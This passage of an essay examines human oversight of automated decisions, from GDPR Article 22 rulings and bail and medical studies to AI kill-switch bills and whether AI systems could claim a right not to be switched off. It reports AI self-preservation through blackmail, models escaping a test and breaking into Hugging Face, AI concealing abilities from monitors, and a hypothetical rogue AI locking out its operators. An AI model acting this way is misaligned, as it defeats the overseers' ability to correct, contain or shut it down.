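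A person who can override an automated decision may or may not have to answer to the people it affects, depending on the job. A surgeon needs her patient's consent, and a judge usually has to hear the defendant. A manager who checks an automated list of staff to dismiss may answer only to his own boss. So human control can protect the people affected if it comes with a duty towards them, which European data protection law is meant to impose.

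### What Article 22 lets people demand

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated loan rejection qualifies, but a film recommendation normally doesn't.

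An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person has at least the right to have a human at the organisation intervene, to state her point of view, and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

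These rights make the reviewer partly accountable to her, but he works for the organisation that rejected her and may reject her again after hearing her case.

The word "solely" also lets a company try to avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve" on everything the software produces. European data protection authorities don't accept this as human involvement. Under their guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

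### Scores that others rely on

Another way around the article is to split the decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about her.

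In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The case concerned OQ, who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. If the Court of Justice had agreed, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could have pointed to an employee who signed the refusal and probably couldn't have explained the score. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never invoke it.

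The ruling is less helpful to an applicant if the lender treats the score as one factor among several, because someone then has to establish how much weight the score had, and the applicant can't tell that from a rejection letter.

The court dealt with part of this problem in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as inadequate. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company had to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

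For the woman with the shop, that could mean learning that the bank would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. She could then show that the bank had the wrong date, or wait a year and apply again. If the company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the secret against her right to know. The court linked the explanation to Article 22 because people can't usefully contest a decision they don't understand.

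### How Britain changed the rule and the EU may change it

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a looser rule, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. In either case, the organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, have a person intervene and contest it.

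So if the woman lives in Munich, her bank needs one of the three exceptions before its software can reject her. In Manchester it generally doesn't, but she can still demand a review. The change matters most to people who would never ask for a review, because they now depend on rights they have to use themselves. The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a decision still counts as automated if an employee only clicks "approve". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

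In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the EU's GDPR to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two wordings could permit much the same decisions, but courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, so the change might have mattered in borderline cases.

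National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have shared the concern. In April, the presidency proposed keeping the prohibition and its limited exemptions in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026). But it kept one of the Commission's ideas, about decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would let a company automate such a decision even if a human could also make it. That would bring "necessary" close to meaning "convenient", since even a bank with a hundred loan officers could call its software necessary.

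The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. The two institutions must then negotiate a final text, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

### Whether human overrides improve decisions

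A right to human intervention is worth more if humans correct the machine's mistakes without adding as many of their own. Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that they do.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge may override it. These overrides are hard to check because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers used the behaviour of those released defendants to help estimate what detained defendants would have done.

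The researchers then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge detains ten people whom the algorithm would release, and releases ten others instead. If 20 per cent of the people she detains would have missed court or committed a crime, and 35 per cent of those she releases do so, her overrides lead to one or two extra cases of misconduct. In the study, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

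*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that compared humans alone, AI alone, and both together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations tended to do well when the human alone was better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used anything like current language models.

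Ben Green used such findings in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) to argue that people mostly can't do the oversight required by the 41 policies he examined. He argued that the policies also give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms and someone to blame when the algorithms fail. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of human oversight works.

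*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a court saw a risk assessment in some bail cases and not in others. As in earlier findings, the assessment didn't make cash bail decisions noticeably more accurate. But the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the judge did. The court and algorithm were different from those Angelova and colleagues studied, so human involvement doesn't always make an algorithm's decisions worse, even for bail.

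Medical trials have also been more encouraging. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors answered written cases about managing patients' care. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who couldn't, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The Swedish MASAI trial, which reported its final results in 2026, randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and radiologists made the final decisions. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it. An earlier report from the trial found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. The trial shows that people and machines can work well together when designers divide the task carefully, but it can't show whether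 the radiologists' overrides helped, because it had no group in which AI decided alone.

All this evidence is about accuracy, which can improve without giving the person affected any more say. A judge who overrides the algorithm may jail a defendant it would have released. A review under Article 22 is less likely to leave the person worse off, because it normally happens after someone has asked for it in response to a bad result. She can also tell the reviewer things the software didn't know, and the best judges in the bail study seem to have succeeded by using that sort of information. The bail results therefore don't show that hearing an appeal is pointless, but they are a better argument against asking an employee to check the machine's decision using the same data.

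### A human decision, a good decision or a choice between them

Article 22 comes close to giving people a right to a human decision. One reason for such a right is that a human can recognise a relevant fact that the form omits. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave another in a 2019 article on artificial intelligence and "role-reversible" judgement, arguing that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror could one day be a defendant and can imagine being one, but an algorithm cannot be imprisoned.

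This argument is persuasive for a criminal trial, where the verdict is partly a community's judgement of one of its members. It is less persuasive in the case of a woman who has waited six months for a decision on her tax refund. She probably wants the right amount soon and doesn't mind whether the person or system that decides her claim could ever owe tax.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that there is no general case for such a right. He finds that it isn't justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, by the need for individual treatment, or by harm to others. Human officials can be biased and inaccurate too, and they don't always give their real reasons. He would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

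In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches what happens. If a bank estimates that each of 1,000 people has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, about 200 of them should default. Huq means the right to cover due process, privacy and equality as well, and he is right to, because calibration alone isn't enough. If 10 per cent of all borrowers default, a bank could give everyone a score of 10 per cent and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them individually. An applicant also can't tell from her own case whether the scores are accurate, so somebody has to test the system on thousands of people. Requiring evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm, as Green demands, would help her more than a right to sue afterwards.

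Someone might extend Huq's view into a right to a well-made decision, whoever makes it. That right suits decisions by the bank and the tax office, which were never the applicant's to make and which she mostly needs others to make well. But it doesn't fit decisions about a person's own body, such as Ms B's decision about her ventilator.

A third proposal would let people choose between a human and a machine. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons include the doctor's role in helping patients work out what they value, and the bias and opacity of AI systems. The right would extend meta-autonomy to patients whose doctors currently decide for them whether to use AI. Given a choice, some people might prefer the machine, such as a loan applicant who expects a loan officer to dislike her accent.

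The difficulties with letting people choose between a human and an automated decision are practical. Suppose a loan officer and a program each reject 10 per cent of the applicants who would repay and approve 10 per cent of those who wouldn't, and their mistakes are unrelated. If anyone rejected by one can try the other, only 1 per cent of good applicants are rejected twice, but 19 per cent of bad ones get a loan. Making applicants choose beforehand keeps both error rates at 10 per cent, but good applicants lose their second chance. A bank might accept the extra defaults, but a court deciding whom to release before trial shouldn't let a defendant choose the less accurate method if other people would bear the risk.

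Being able to choose a human over the software is also of little use if no human is available. Brown and Yamoah want patients to know when an autonomous system is diagnosing them, and want every such system to have a human override. But a clinic may use the tuberculosis software because it has nobody to read the X-rays. If a patient there insists on a radiologist, she may get no diagnosis, and her family may catch the disease. A second test, or a clinician who reviews disputed scans once a week, would help her more than a right to refuse.

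These rights needn't conflict. Everyone has an interest in a system that works, including people who will never appeal. Someone facing a serious loss also needs a person who can listen to her and change the result. A choice between human and machine makes most sense when both are available and the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing. Prunkl recommends telling citizens openly which freedoms and opportunities a system affects and what trade-offs it involves. They would need this information under any of these proposals.

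### The cellist's chemotherapy

The people affected by automated decisions should be easiest to protect in medicine, because doctors already need their patients' consent. In 2019, the philosopher Rosalind McDougall warned that an AI system that ranked cancer treatments by survival alone would impose that priority on patients with different priorities. She wanted systems that could take each patient's values into account.

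Ruth, a cellist, has had surgery for bowel cancer and needs chemotherapy. Her oncologist, Dr Lee, could add a second drug to the standard one. In this imaginary case, it would raise her chance of surviving five years from 71 to 75 per cent, but would leave 15 per cent of patients with permanently numb fingers. Ruth tells the hospital's program that surviving without being able to play would be worth about half as much to her as surviving with her playing intact. If survival with her playing intact counts as 1 and death as 0, her options are worth:

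- **Standard drug alone:** 0.71
- **Both drugs:** 0.75 × (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.69

The program recommends the standard drug alone by a narrow margin. Dr Lee overrides it and orders both drugs because he thinks four more survivors in every hundred are worth some numbness in the fingers. He understands the program, has the authority to overrule it, and does so in time, so his decision passes the usual tests of human oversight.

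Dr Lee's override served his own priorities. If he scored life with numb fingers at 0.95 instead of 0.5, both drugs would come out at 0.74, so he accepts the program's facts but puts a different value on Ruth's playing, which is for her to decide. If he doesn't mention the alternative, he also breaks English law. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives, and a risk of numb fingers is plainly material to a cellist.

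He might have had a better reason. Perhaps her latest test shows a type of tumour that the second drug treats unusually well, raising her chance of survival to 80 per cent. Taking both drugs would then be worth 0.74 by Ruth's own standards, and the program would have recommended it if it had seen the test. Or perhaps she told Dr Lee last week that arthritis had already ended her playing, so her answers to the program are out of date. In either case, he would be correcting a mistake that kept Ruth from getting what she wants, and the override could serve her autonomy.

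Even then, he should correct the mistake and ask her, instead of ordering the drugs. She has capacity, so neither he nor the program needs to use substituted judgement. She might hear that the second drug works better than anyone thought and still refuse it.

The patient's right is mainly to refuse treatment. If the program had recommended a drug that Dr Lee believed would harm her without helping, he could decline to prescribe it, however well it matched her stated priorities, and she could seek a second opinion. His responsibility as a doctor would justify that override, but it wouldn't justify giving her a drug she doesn't want.

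To make these cases easier to tell apart, the hospital's override form could ask whether the doctor disagrees with the program's facts or with the patient's priorities. If he chose the priorities, he would have to speak to her before the order went through. That would add a few minutes to an appointment, and Ruth would find out about the second drug before it affected her fingers.

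## Who may switch a system off when other people rely on it

Dr Lee overruled the hospital's program for one patient. The company that runs the program could withdraw it from every hospital overnight, and a government might be able to make the company do so. This would take the program away from doctors and patients who wanted to keep using it, without asking them, even though the autonomy principle seems to protect the right to switch off a machine.

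### Three meanings of a right to switch off

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. People who talk about a right to switch off an AI system may also mean different things:

- **A liberty to stop using it.** Nadia can give up her shopping assistant whenever she likes, and she wrongs nobody by doing so.
- **A claim to a working off switch.** Someone else, usually the company that makes the assistant, has a duty to give her a reliable way to stop it.
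- **A power to end its operation for everyone.** The company can shut the assistant down, and all its customers lose it, including Nadia.

The autonomy principle most directly supports a person's liberty to stop using an AI system. When Nadia stops using her assistant, she takes back the decisions she delegated to it, and everyone else's assistant keeps running.

The claim needs further argument because meeting it requires work and money from the company. Nadia's liberty to give up the assistant isn't worth much if it keeps buying things after she tells it to stop. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to provide an off switch for overseers.

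The autonomy principle counts both for and against the power to switch off an AI assistant. If it lets customers take back a task they chose to delegate, it should also let them leave the task with the assistant. Whoever shuts the assistant down for everybody overrides all those customers' choices, and needs a further justification, such as preventing harm to others. Ownership provides part of that justification, since a company may normally stop selling a product, but it doesn't settle what the company owes to people it encouraged to rely on the assistant.

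The dispute in the taxi is hard partly because the woman can't use her liberty to get out without using the power to stop the car. When she stops it, she also interrupts the man's trip.

### A brain implant its wearer wanted to keep

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, took part in a trial of a brain implant that began in 2010. Electrodes recorded her brain's activity, and a handheld device showed whether her risk of a seizure was low, moderate or high. When the risk was high, she could take medication or get somewhere safe. She came to feel that the implant was part of her.

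NeuroVista, the American company behind the trial, ran out of money in 2013, and the participants had to give up their implants. Leggett resisted, and she and her husband tried to buy her implant. She was the last participant to have the device removed. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook described her case in *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (2023) and argued that removing such a device against the wearer's wishes may raise a human rights issue.

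Leggett wanted to keep the implant in her body and wanted it to go on working. She had a very good case for keeping it in, because taking it out requires surgery. The principle that protected Ms B from unwanted ventilation also protects a patient from an unwanted operation, even when the company behind the implant goes bankrupt.

Her case for keeping the implant working is weaker, because other people would have to maintain the software, replace worn parts and treat any infection. A right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to make others provide it, and after NeuroVista failed, nobody was responsible for this work. A patient might therefore be entirely free to keep her implant but have little reason to. If she then agreed to have it removed, her consent wouldn't show that she wanted it out.

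Users of the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a limited form of artificial vision, faced the same problem, although they could keep their implants. In 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that the implant's maker, Second Sight, had stopped supporting it. More than 350 people had received one, and if a part broke, they might lose the vision it gave them.

A company can fairly say that a trial has to end sometime and that participants know this when they join. Their agreement matters, but they give it before they know what living with the device is like. The surgeon's argument that a patient should try a treatment before deciding about it failed against Ms B, who was refusing one, but it is stronger in Leggett's case because she had lived with the implant and knew what she would lose.

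### Chat models and companions that people miss

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or a writing partner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew it again. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

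That figure is less decisive than it looks. It leaves out people who wanted GPT-4o but wouldn't or couldn't pay, because only subscribers could choose the model by then. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1 per cent of them could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

GPT-4o's users had no right to make OpenAI run it forever. Since they could stop paying at any time, it seems fair that the company could stop selling it. But OpenAI had never published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone else would need to run it. So when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its users couldn't take it elsewhere.

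How much justification OpenAI needed depends partly on why it withdrew the model. If the model cost too much to run for so few people, withdrawing it was an ordinary business decision, and the company mainly owed its customers fair warning. Two weeks' notice is short for someone who has talked to the same model every evening for a year, especially after the company promised plenty of notice.

Withdrawing the model for its users' own good would be harder to defend, although there were grounds for concern. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people too much, and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, later sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged him. Evidence like this can justify protecting users who are very young, deceived or in crisis. It doesn't show that a competent adult who understands the model's faults and uses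 it to practise for job interviews needs protecting from it. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that users' affection for GPT-4o is poor evidence that it was good for them, but their affection isn't evidence of harm either.

A company can also take away what people rely on while leaving the product running. In February 2023 the makers of Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic conversations, and some users complained that their companions had turned into strangers. The company soon restored the earlier behaviour for people who had joined before the change. A firm that markets an app as a partner encourages more reliance than one that sells a spelling checker, so on Mill's account of reliance it has greater obligations.

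### The order that switched off Mythos and Fable

According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The order forced the company to cut off its own customers. A legal article on Mondaq explains that the government feared people could misuse Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

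The order was based on export control rules. These exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country, but they can also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate American users from everyone else, so it disabled both models for all users.

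Preventing cyberattacks is a good reason to override people's choices, but nationality is a poor predictor of who will carry one out. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept his access while a British hospital's security team lost theirs. Instead, both lost access, as did many people who only wanted help with their work.

British users lost the models without warning. They had little hope of compensation, because Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. Hosting the models in Britain wouldn't have prevented the shutdown, since a company can remotely shut down a service running in another country.

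The harm a shutdown does depends heavily on how long it lasts. Mondaq's example is an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to take on new clients by entering their details, running compliance checks and sending out terms. The practice might cope without the agent for a few days, but weeks or months without it could be disastrous.

According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the episode showed that the US government has enormous power over the most advanced AI models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. That objection holds even if this order was wise, because a company still can't predict what would trigger the next one, and its customers don't know what evidence would end it.

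### What the 2026 proposals would allow

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers want kill switches but haven't made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. The main proposals of 2026 differ on all three points.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

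The AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide when to switch a system off. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican senator John Kennedy, wants anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a panel of experts to study the idea, according to The Indian Express (2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have made kill switches compulsory. In Britain, an MP proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to give the government the power to shut AI systems down.

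| Proposal | Who would decide | Threshold | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The US homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A "covered incident" has occurred | The company can ask the secretary to reconsider, and can go to a federal appeals court | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that developed the system | In Kennedy's description, the system becomes uncontrollable | No government order to appeal against | Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September; Tom Kean introduced a House bill on 24 September |
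| California's executive order | Nobody yet | None yet | None yet | Newsom issued it on 18 September; the panel is to study the options |
| British amendment | The government | Reasonable grounds to believe a system is compromised and likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life | Mondaq mentions none | The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September |

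*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the British refusal. Its headline quotes the objection that superintelligent systems built in America would overwhelm Britain anyway. That is a fair point about systems running abroad, but it doesn't apply to a dangerous system in a British data centre. The EU's AI Act already gives authorities a narrower power to order the withdrawal of a high-risk system in certain circumstances, though it's unclear how this would work if the system ran outside the EU.

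The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary could act after any of these incidents:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
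- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down
- the system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

The threshold of ten deaths is high, but the one about unintended goals, read literally, could be low enough to cover a chatbot that keeps steering customers towards a product nobody told it to sell. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could start by having the company slow a system down or disable one ability.

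The bill would not clearly have authorised the June order. It requires an incident that has already happened and mostly concerns what a system does against its developer's wishes, whereas the government feared what hackers might do with Mythos. But the bill doesn't repeal export controls, so officials could still use them when the bill's conditions weren't met.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days from the original order to go to court. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the order. It gives this right of appeal only to the company. The accountancy practice could expect to be notified if practicable, but couldn't use the bill to contest the order.

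The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, he would have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for mandatory kill switches in both parties. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and encouraged companies to police themselves.

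### The case for an emergency power

An AI system can endanger people who never chose to use it. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face hadn't delegated anything to those models and couldn't switch them off. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

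OpenAI could have stopped its models, and a company usually knows its own system better than any official. But the company loses money for every hour the system is off, and the people at risk may have no connection to the company. That is the main reason to give someone outside the company the final say. A law can also set the procedure before an emergency. The government had not set one before it used export controls in June.

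The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for a government off switch than the switch's sponsors suggest. If a company doesn't know that its models have escaped its control, the government probably doesn't know either, and neither can stop an attack it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring might have helped more than a new legal power.

The bill might not have covered the attack, because an incident has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test. Officials could argue that it stopped being a test when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A court might agree, but the question should be settled before an emergency.

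The fines may also be too small to make a very large company obey. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year from a system would earn $100 million a day by leaving it on. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the law, but that takes time too.

### Whether a switch would work

The most common practical objection is that there is no single switch that turns everything off. A large system may run in many data centres with backup power, and smaller models run on laptops and phones. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that in an attack on national infrastructure, someone would have to find all of the AI before shutting it down.

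This objection is much stronger for some systems than for others. Most advanced models run in data centres and reach people over the internet, so a company can cut off its users fairly easily, as Anthropic did in June. But if anyone can download a model's weights, no order to its developer will erase the copies.

A dangerous system might also resist being switched off. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Ordering the company to shut it down would then achieve little unless its staff could still cut the power or the network connection. The scenario is imaginary, but it is a reason not to assume that anyone with the legal power to stop a system can actually do so, and to build and test the means of stopping it before anyone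 needs them.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a different proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation could stop a system even if its developer refused to cooperate. But redesigning chips could take years, and a lapsed authorisation might stop harmless work along with dangerous work.

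In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that he expects companies to meet the government's requirements and then stop, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This could happen with almost any safety rule, and it is a reason not to rely on a switch alone. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security similarly told ITPro that a switch wouldn't make AI secure, but would set an emergency minimum for developers to meet.

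### Who would bear the cost of a shutdown

Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would exempt most such software. However, a small company's prescription checker may run on a large company's model. If officials shut down that model, the checker also stops protecting patients, who may never have heard of either company.

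Suppose that on Monday officials believe a malfunctioning system has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage in the next day, and that switching it off would cost the businesses that rely on it $80 million a day. The expected damage is $200 million, so they should switch it off. By Thursday, engineers have traced the fault and put the chance at 0.2 per cent. The expected damage is now $20 million a day, so keeping the system off does four times as much harm as it prevents. Officials in a real emergency won't have such precise figures, and deaths are hard to convert into dollars, but a shutdown order that was right when it was given can become wrong within a week.

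The bill partly meets this objection. When writing the rules for companies, the secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Such a fallback would resemble a safe state for the people who depend on the system. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill doesn't explicitly require the secretary to weigh the harm of the shutdown itself.

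Stopping only part of a system also does less damage. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account in an emergency. Many organisations seem to lack such a tool. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells data security software, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

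### Abuse and attack

A government that can switch off a dangerous system can also switch off one belonging to a company it dislikes. This is a plausible risk. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a law it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

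Supporters of a new law can reply that the government has already shown it can shut down a model by letter, so without a statute officials keep a power that has no clear standard. Mondaq reports that American technology companies want a transparent framework that is less open to political pressure. This is a good argument for a law that replaces the existing power, but a weaker one for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would add to it.

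Another danger, according to an opinion piece on CyberScoop, is that a compulsory switch would give attackers a new target. The piece compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that the US government proposed in 1993. Each chip came with a spare key for officials, and critics feared that thieves might get the keys too.

The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair. Under the bill, the company keeps the controls and carries out the order itself, so the government would hold nothing like a spare key. The company also needs a way to stop its own servers whether or not the law requires one. Still, a tool that shuts down a whole service in seconds is worth stealing, especially when many hospitals and banks depend on that service. The plan for licensed chips looks more like the Clipper Chip, because whoever controlled the licences could stop a great deal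 of computing at once.

### Whether the system could have a claim too

So far, only people have had a claim to keep a system running. For the system to have a claim of its own, several things would have to be true:

- **It has interests.** Things can go well or badly for the system itself, and not only for its users.
- **Being switched off harms those interests.** A pause might do it no harm at all.
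- **The harm is serious enough to count** against other people's reasons for switching it off.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or capable enough as agents to matter morally. That would bear on the first condition but wouldn't establish the others.

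A system's protests against being switched off are weak evidence that it has an interest in staying on. The Indian Express mentions Anthropic research in which a model was willing to resort to blackmail when something threatened its "self-preservation". But a machine may resist shutdown only to finish a task, and a chatbot may be imitating the vast amount of human writing about the fear of death that it learned from.

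Even a conscious system might lose little by being switched off, because a company can store its weights and start it again. Being switched off might be more like a general anaesthetic, while deleting the weights would be closer to death. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly in case the models' welfare matters. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a company to preserve the weights after an emergency order. If a system did turn out to have a claim, that claim would therefore be a much stronger reason against deleting it to save storage space than against stopping it during an attack, when even a person's liberty can be restricted to protect others.
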